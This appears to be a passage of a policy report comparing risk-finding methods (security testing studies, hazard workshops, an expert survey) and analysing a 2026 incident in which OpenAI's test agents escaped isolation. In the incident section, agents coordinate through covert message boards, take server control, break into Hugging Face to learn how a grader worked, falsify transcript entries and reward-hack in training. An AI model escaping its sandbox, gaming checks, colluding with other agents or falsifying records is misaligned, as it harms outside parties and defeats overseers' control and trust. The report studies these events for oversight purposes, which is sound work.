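| The model was weak at ranking conflicting instructions | OpenAI's own release tests and the contest | Both found it |
| Some attacks worked only on agents | Contest | A selected red team could have found them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether one did |

OpenAI's own testing and the contest overlapped most clearly on the model's weakness with conflicting instructions. Before the release, OpenAI had found in a fixed test that gpt-oss-20b resisted a user's attempts to override its instructions 64% of the time, against 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to explain the gap. In the contest, Ye's team added a working attack and a possible explanation.

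Otherwise, the stages had little chance to produce overlapping findings, because the worst-case test measured what the larger model could do without safeguards, while contest entrants looked for unwanted behaviour in the smaller one. The differences between their findings are therefore weak evidence of whether experts, auditors and crowds notice different things when they examine the same target. Outsiders also can't judge how much the contest added, because OpenAI has not published lists of the entries it confirmed or the flaws it had already found.

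## Do different methods find different problems? Comparisons on the same target

To learn whether different methods find different problems, researchers have to run them on the same target and count the problems that more than one method finds. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was not such a comparison, but software security and health care have some. In most of them, the methods' findings overlapped surprisingly little, although the choice of method was not always the reason.

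### Four ways of testing medical-records software

Austin's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), compares four ways of finding security flaws in two programs that store patients' records. It includes work from *One Technique Is Not Enough*, a paper Austin wrote with Laurie Williams.

- **Exploratory testing:** people attack the running program by hand, guided by experience and instinct.
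- **Systematic testing:** people work through a written plan of tests by hand.
- **Automated attacks:** a tool sends the running program large numbers of malformed inputs.
- **Code scanning:** a tool searches the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

Exploratory testing resembles red teaming, and systematic testing resembles an audit against a fixed standard. Austin found almost no individual flaw with more than one technique. Systematic testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing check on who is logging in, while code scanning found the most programming errors. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, tested a third program and again found little overlap between the techniques.

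These studies involved little exploration. Six people spent a combined 30 hours on one program and found eight flaws. On each of the other two programs, one person spent about 15 hours and found at most one flaw.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. The target was OpenMRS, a records system that clinics use in many countries. It has almost four million lines of code, while each of the earlier programs had fewer than 500,000. Five researchers did most of the work, with help from students on a graduate security course.

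| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found | Students' average finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attacks (two tools) | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Code scanning (two tools) | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| All techniques | 1,033 | 329 | | |

Only 30 of the 1,033 flaws were found by more than one technique. This is largely because code scanning shared only one flaw with the other three techniques. The techniques that attack the running program overlapped more. Exploratory testing must have found at least 24 of the 37 flaws that systematic testing found, so systematic testing would have added few new flaws after exploratory testing.

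The two code scanners also found mostly different flaws. One found 598 and the other 235, but they had only 10 in common. One scanner found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker pass off commands as ordinary data, and the other found none. Two tools of the same kind can therefore complement each other as much as two different methods.

Code scanning was less useful than the totals suggest. Fewer than a fifth of the flaws it found were among the more severe, while exploratory testing found half of all the severe flaws. Systematic testing found few flaws but covered nine of the ten categories in a standard list of web security risks, while the other techniques covered seven each. No technique found flaws in the tenth category, outdated third-party components, because Elder and colleagues had left out the tools that detect them.

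### Disagreement about finds per hour

The fastest technique differed between the studies. In Austin's work, automated attacks found 71 flaws an hour in one program and 22 in the other, while neither manual technique found even one an hour. In the later study, automated attacks were the slowest technique and exploratory testing was the fastest.

The difference may come mainly from how the researchers counted flaws. In OpenMRS, 787 correct alerts from the automated attack tools pointed to only 23 separate flaws. Elder's team suspects that the earlier studies counted each alert as a flaw, but could not confirm this because those studies did not publish their counting rules. False alarms also took up time. One attack tool produced 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were wrong.

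Experience also affects how quickly people find flaws. The researchers estimated that they found 18 to 32 flaws an hour when they reviewed the code scanners' results themselves, while the students averaged about one. The hourly rates in both projects exclude time spent setting up and running the tools, which favours automation.

Multiplying one person's hourly rate by the hours a group works also overstates how many flaws the group will find. Sixty-two students each explored OpenMRS for three hours, and together they found 185 distinct flaws in those 186 hours. That is about one an hour, less than half the average rate that students reported, because many of them found the same flaws and some of their reports were wrong. Given this overlap, a company that doubles its red team should not expect twice as many distinct findings.

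### Two workshops on one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways for a group to identify risks by discussion, which is closer to what an expert panel does. The target was a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Each method had its own group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators ran both workshops on the same day and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

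In the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. In Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), the group lists the ways each step could fail, rates their likelihood and severity, and decides which need further analysis.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
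| Risks per working hour | About 31 | About 13 |
| Fully matched by the other workshop | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

SWIFT was faster, partly because it involves less analysis of each risk, but the group using it missed much of what the HFMEA group considered most urgent. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these fully matched a risk the SWIFT group found, and five partly matched.

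The difference may come from the people involved rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and agreed on only a few risks. The London researchers ran each method only once, so they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. A second group using SWIFT might have added as many new risks as the HFMEA group did.

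Both workshops also missed problems the service already knew about. Incident investigations and interviews had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major danger, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure.

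Some of these gaps arose because the shared diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control. Two methods that start from the same description of a system can miss the same problems. For example, a red team and an expert panel that both start with a developer's list of threats could both miss a threat that isn't on it, even if they work differently afterwards.

Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, but 49 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) used a single method, and 12 used two.

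### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two methods each find half of the hazards in a system. If their misses are unrelated, the second method will find half of what the first one missed, so together they will find 75% of the hazards.

This calculation fails if some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard, and each method has a 90% chance of finding any given easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each method still finds 50% on average. Together, they miss 1% of the easy hazards (10% × 10%) and 81% of the hard ones (90% × 90%). Overall, they miss 41% and find 59%, rather than 75%.

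This is because a hazard the first method misses is probably a hard one. In this example, 90% of the hazards left after the first search are hard, so the second method finds only 18% of those remaining. Adding more methods with the same weakness raises the total slowly. Five would find about 70% of the hazards, whereas the simple multiplication gives 97%.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular fault and b the chance that method B misses it. Both chances vary from fault to fault. If the searchers do not influence each other, the share of faults that both methods miss is

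average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The first term on the right is the simple multiplication. The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example above it is 0.16, the difference between 41% and 25%.

When people apply the same method twice, a and b are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than simple multiplication predicts, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different methods can do better than that prediction if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. If this were true of the hazards in the example, the pair would miss only 9% (10% × 90%) and find 91%.

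| Two methods that each find 50% | Hazards both miss | Hazards at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated | 25% | 75% |
| The same hazards are hard for both | 41% | 59% |
| Hazards hard for one are easy for the other | 9% | 91% |

Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on data from an experiment with railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, choosing them from faults engineers had made in real projects. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 by running tests. The researchers measured each fault's difficulty by the share of students who missed it, then used these measurements to calculate how well different pairs of searches would do.

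| Pair of searches | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people reading the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people running tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairing one code reader with one tester worked best for both programs, even though code reading was the better method on its own. For program 2, the mixed pair did better than would be expected from multiplying the two groups' miss rates, because the groups tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

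Littlewood's team also proved more generally that if repeating method A would leave as many faults as repeating method B, using each once will leave fewer than repeating either. This supports spreading effort across methods, but only if they are about equally good for the same cost. If one is much better, repeating it can be the best choice. The best pair also depends on which faults are present, and nobody knows that in advance for a new system.

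A method that finds more faults does not necessarily reduce risk more, because it could find many faults that rarely cause trouble and miss the one that causes most failures. The same mathematics works if each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure, but developers do not have that data for a new AI system.

### Using the overlap to estimate what remains

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of hazards from the overlap between two methods' findings. The simplest form leaves out the usual correction for small samples. Suppose one method finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second method found six of the first method's 20, or 30%. If its 15 hazards are also 30% of all the hazards, the total is 50 (20 × 15 ÷ 6). The two methods have found 29 different hazards, so about 21 remain.

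The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared hazards. It would be 60 with five in common and about 43 with seven. It also depends on which findings people count as the same. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks, of which the workshops had found about 110. Counting every partial match as a full match would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring partial matches would raise it to almost 260.

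The error is larger when some hazards are hard for both methods to find. For example, two methods might each find 90% of 50 easy hazards and 10% of 50 hard ones. Each method then finds 50 hazards, and 41 are on both lists. The estimated total is 61 (50 × 50 ÷ 41). The two methods have found 59 different hazards, so the searchers would conclude that only two remained, when they had missed 41 of the 100.

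In the extreme case, neither method can find a certain kind of hazard. Such hazards appear on neither list, so they do not affect the estimate. The figure of 190 for the warfarin service is therefore at best an estimate of the risks that workshops using that diagram could have found.

The estimate is too high when the methods look for different things. If the hazards that were hard for one method were easy for the other, the lists would have only nine hazards in common and the estimate would be 278, nearly three times the true total. For the two code scanners in the OpenMRS study, the version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives an estimate of almost 13,000 flaws. A more likely explanation for the tiny overlap is that the scanners had different rules about what to look for.

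Capture-recapture therefore works better for two teams doing similar work than for a red team and an expert panel. Even with similar teams, a low estimate of the number of problems still unfound is poor evidence that a system is safe, though a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking.

### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of AI in 2025 or 2026, in which an expert panel, a red team, an audit and an open challenge examined the same system and researchers counted the overlap in the problems they found. The auditing games come closest. Researchers could use the AuditBench results, for example, to check whether different tools miss the same planted flaws, but that would compare tools within one method, not the four methods with one another.

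An experiment comparing methods on AI would also be harder to score than one on ordinary software. Two reports of a software flaw usually describe the same problem if they point to the same lines of code. A language model's failures can't be located this way, so two attacks that look different may exploit the same weakness, and a single fix may stop both, one or neither. The methods also produce different kinds of results. A panel might warn that a model could help criminals, while a red team might report one conversation in which it did.

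Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by planting several different flaws in one model and giving separate teams the same number of hours to find them. They would need at least two teams per method to tell whether differences in results came from the method or the team, which Potts and colleagues could not do. They would still learn little about harms that develop over months of use.

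### What experts expect to work

Without such an experiment, much of the evidence about combining methods for AI is opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias.

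| Measure | Experts who agreed, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |

All four are among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities, based on how experts rated the measures and how often they chose them for a combination. Bug bounties were one of the 27 measures surveyed but were not prioritized. Red teaming was not a separate measure, though it was included in outside assessment of a company's tests, and some experts proposed adding coordinated red teaming. The results therefore cannot be used to rank expert panels, red teams, audits and open challenges.

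The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, more than chose any other measure. Many favoured independent scrutiny because companies might overlook risks in their own products, and several warned against relying too heavily on particular technical fixes. Some thought audits alone would not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

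The published results show how often experts picked each measure, but not which measures they picked together. Experts might favor two measures because they expect both to catch the same serious problems, in which case using both would add little. A few measures ranked differently in combinations than on their own. Banning high-stakes uses of a model, for example, ranked higher in combinations. This may mean that experts saw the ban as a useful complement to other measures, but Uuk's team cautions that such differences might only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

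Uuk's team asked survey participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This lets experts compare the measures in principle, but it excludes cases where an auditor lacks access, runs out of time or misses the flaw. A high rating for audits therefore reflects experts' opinion of good audits and doesn't estimate how often real ones succeed. Several participants said that the measures' effectiveness depended on conditions like those they were told to assume.

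The sample may also have been skewed towards supporters of outside scrutiny. Only a quarter of the 303 experts invited completed the survey, and people from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The experts gave their views in August 2024, before the auditing games of 2025 and 2026 measured how often auditors miss planted flaws.

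## A risk that surfaced as an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face's security monitoring caught the intrusion, and OpenAI realised a week later that its agents were responsible. No expert panel, red team, audit or open challenge uncovered what the agents were doing. Three inquiries then examined the incident, with very different access to the evidence.

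### Who noticed what

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells.

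OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, left messages for one another on an internal server that supplies software | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access |
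| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
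| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff therefore saw parts of the problem three times before the intrusion. In June, responders recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Stopping it would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been communicating through it or understand why that mattered. Their repair blocked the route the agents had used, but the agents found another and were back on the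 internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

Hugging Face used language models to sort security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run itself. METR's investigators later had the same problem with OpenAI's safeguards, until OpenAI turned them off for the inquiry.

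Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. It suggested that someone had got past the safeguards of a commercial model or used a downloadable model without restrictions. It did not mention that a developer might have switched off the safeguards for a test.

The two companies found the connection by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its records. By OpenAI's account, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

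### Three inquiries

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. They are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI followed on 21 September with a thematic brief.

| | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff, and records of training and tests | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Both companies' disclosures, METR's report and wider research |
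| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | Published two months after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Main conclusion | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents combined to produce the behaviour | About 1,200 agents shared messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored | A misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together |

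OpenAI was the only one of the three that could study how the behaviour had developed. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious forms became much more common. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI published charts of these trends but not the records behind them, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

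The choice of test also contributed. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 compared with 7/700). METR cites an estimate from the ExploitGym team that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. That is higher than the 22% of tasks left unsolved, but both figures could be right if some agents had reached correct answers in ways the test did not intend.

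The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their main message board. In their reasoning text, the agents described the obstacle as an automated grader that would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how this grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

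If the agents were looking for answers, keeping answers off the internet would have removed much of the reason for the attack. On METR's account, that would have had little effect. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped in either case.

METR's three investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it. Some of the transcripts were also unreliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. The cases METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful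 falsification would have been harder to detect.

More time and data made the inquiry much better. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. After METR described the gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This set came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Few auditors can estimate how much of the relevant evidence they have seen.

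### How independent was the investigation?

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. METR's investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

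A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could have withdrawn its cooperation if it disliked the findings. This objection is stronger for what the report omits than for what it contains. The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and METR explained the terms of its work. But the agreed scope left OpenAI as the main source on its most embarrassing decision, to let the test continue in June. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

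CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that had been working with OpenAI's lawyers, helped OpenAI validate its key findings. The technical report does not present CrowdStrike's conclusions separately.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on evidence that others had published. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the panel's brief, lists METR's investigation among its sources, and METR had relied on records from OpenAI. Agreement among the three inquiries is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would have been. The panel added a comparison of the incident with other research. It noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems. It did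 not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control or recommend any policy.

### Corporate negligence or a model problem?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the panel should have paid more attention to who built and ran the system, and to what the company gained by neglecting security.

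They also object to the panel's brief describing agents as taking risks "willingly" for the benefit of the group. They argue that a model's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible in its context. This is a good reason to be cautious about METR's account of why the agents attacked, which relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, but it does not cast doubt on the intrusion itself, which both companies traced through their own systems.

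*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) had made a related criticism of the panel's preliminary report in July. The report defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, although one passage identified design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

The September brief anticipates part of the criticism by explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel's mandate may explain why it did not assign blame. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as scientific and non-political, allowing the panel to inform policy but not prescribe it.

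The evidence supports both explanations, poor oversight and a flawed model. OpenAI's staff left a test running after they had seen agents exceed its limits, which was a failure of oversight regardless of any flaw in the model. But OpenAI's training data also showed the behaviour becoming more common, so better isolation alone would have left a model inclined to look for ways out. OpenAI was also responsible for the training, so a flaw in the model does not excuse the company.

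OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, records that models from Meta and Anthropic also escaped controlled environments. These cases do not settle the argument, because the companies could share a careless approach to testing, a training method that encourages such behaviour, or both.

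Tucker and colleagues argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action. The panel's brief considers liability but raises difficult questions, such as what counts as reasonable care and who pays for losses too large for one firm. Two legal commentators also see gaps in the law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds the gaps especially serious for model developers. Regulation may not fill these gaps, as Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption for testing probably puts the case outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act. But the OECD's database records an official investigation by the state of Alabama.

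### The panel's own independence

Critics have also questioned how the UN panel guards against conflicts of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it secures or demonstrates its independence. The later article by three of them lists the panel's opacity among its main objections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces part of the problem to the panel's creation. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the founding resolution did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure, whereas a body of all member states decides such rules for the UN's climate panel, including those on conflicts of interest.

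The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by several of its agencies (Euronews, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its members serve in a personal capacity, that its secretariat does not direct their scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. These assurances address pressure from the UN and governments but not members' ties to AI companies, which matter more when the subject is one company's conduct. The EU panel's published declarations of interest at least let outsiders look for such ties.

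### Earlier warnings

Experts had described this kind of risk before the incident. In February 2026, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said a key emerging risk was agents that can use credentials and the internet and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). All of those features were present in the incident five months later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In July, the UN panel's preliminary report warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would not violate instructions, Rudaw reported.

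OpenAI had also studied the underlying problem, reward hacking, for about a decade. In reward hacking, a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Still, one person who investigated the incident for METR's report titled a personal account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The warnings described a type of behaviour but not how the staff on duty should respond to it. On 27 June, the responders had a description of agents communicating without permission but no rule that this should stop a test. In such a moment, a general warning is useful only if somebody has already used it to set a threshold and given a particular person the authority to act when that threshold is crossed.

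OpenAI had also concentrated its protections outside research tests. Its software for monitoring models' reasoning mainly covered employees' use of coding agents, and the safeguards in its products were switched off for ExploitGym. The test measured how well models could attack software, and the isolation around it was assumed to work. A red team assigned to escape the test environment might have found the weak points, but outside panels could not have, because they could not see the company's internal tests.

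OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after learning what to look for. An alert might not have stopped the attack anyway, since staff received one in June and let the test continue. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

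### Harm caused by testing

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a safety test, to decide which safeguards its models would need. To measure the most a model can do, testers remove protections, provide tools and allow a lot of computing time. Each of these choices also makes an escape more likely or more damaging. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But testers cannot simply choose smaller computing budgets, because larger ones are one of the best ways to avoid underestimating a model, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests with 100 million tokens showed.

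Restoring some safeguards would reduce the danger. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had the instructions and software setup used in its products. But worst-case tests, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, assume that attackers will remove protections, so testers who run such tests have to rely on isolation.

Outside assessors face the same problem. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, disclosed incidents connected with their own testing. METR cites the institute's report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests as a case in which other companies' agents had improvised message boards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said the incidents involving the two organisations were separate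 from the attack on Hugging Face.

These cases complicate the argument for giving outsiders deeper access, because every organisation that runs a model without safeguards needs isolation at least as good as the developer's. Running all such tests on the developer's computers would limit the number of places a model could escape from, but it would also make assessors more dependent on the company they are assessing.

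The people a test puts at risk may have had no say in it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in ExploitGym, yet it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Agents also used another service's customer's account and took over a program that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. A developer deciding whether to run a dangerous test will tend to underestimate the potential harm if some of it may fall on outsiders.

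### What changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and shut down the research model over the following days. It encrypted the model and restricted access, which made another escape less likely but prevented METR from running experiments on the model. METR could not test, for example, whether the model would have behaved this way if every task had been possible.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and begun using AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening when a model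 misbehaves during training, but it does not give them in its report.

METR has called on companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones traced to their causes in training, ideally by independent researchers. Its own inquiry at OpenAI did not trace causes back to training. Governments have also responded, with formal questions from the EU's AI Office and the voluntary White House accord in September.

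Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. There is no public evidence that the Hugging Face incident caused the decision. It is unusual for test results to stop a release, and none of the six red-team exercises examined by Feffer and colleagues had done so.
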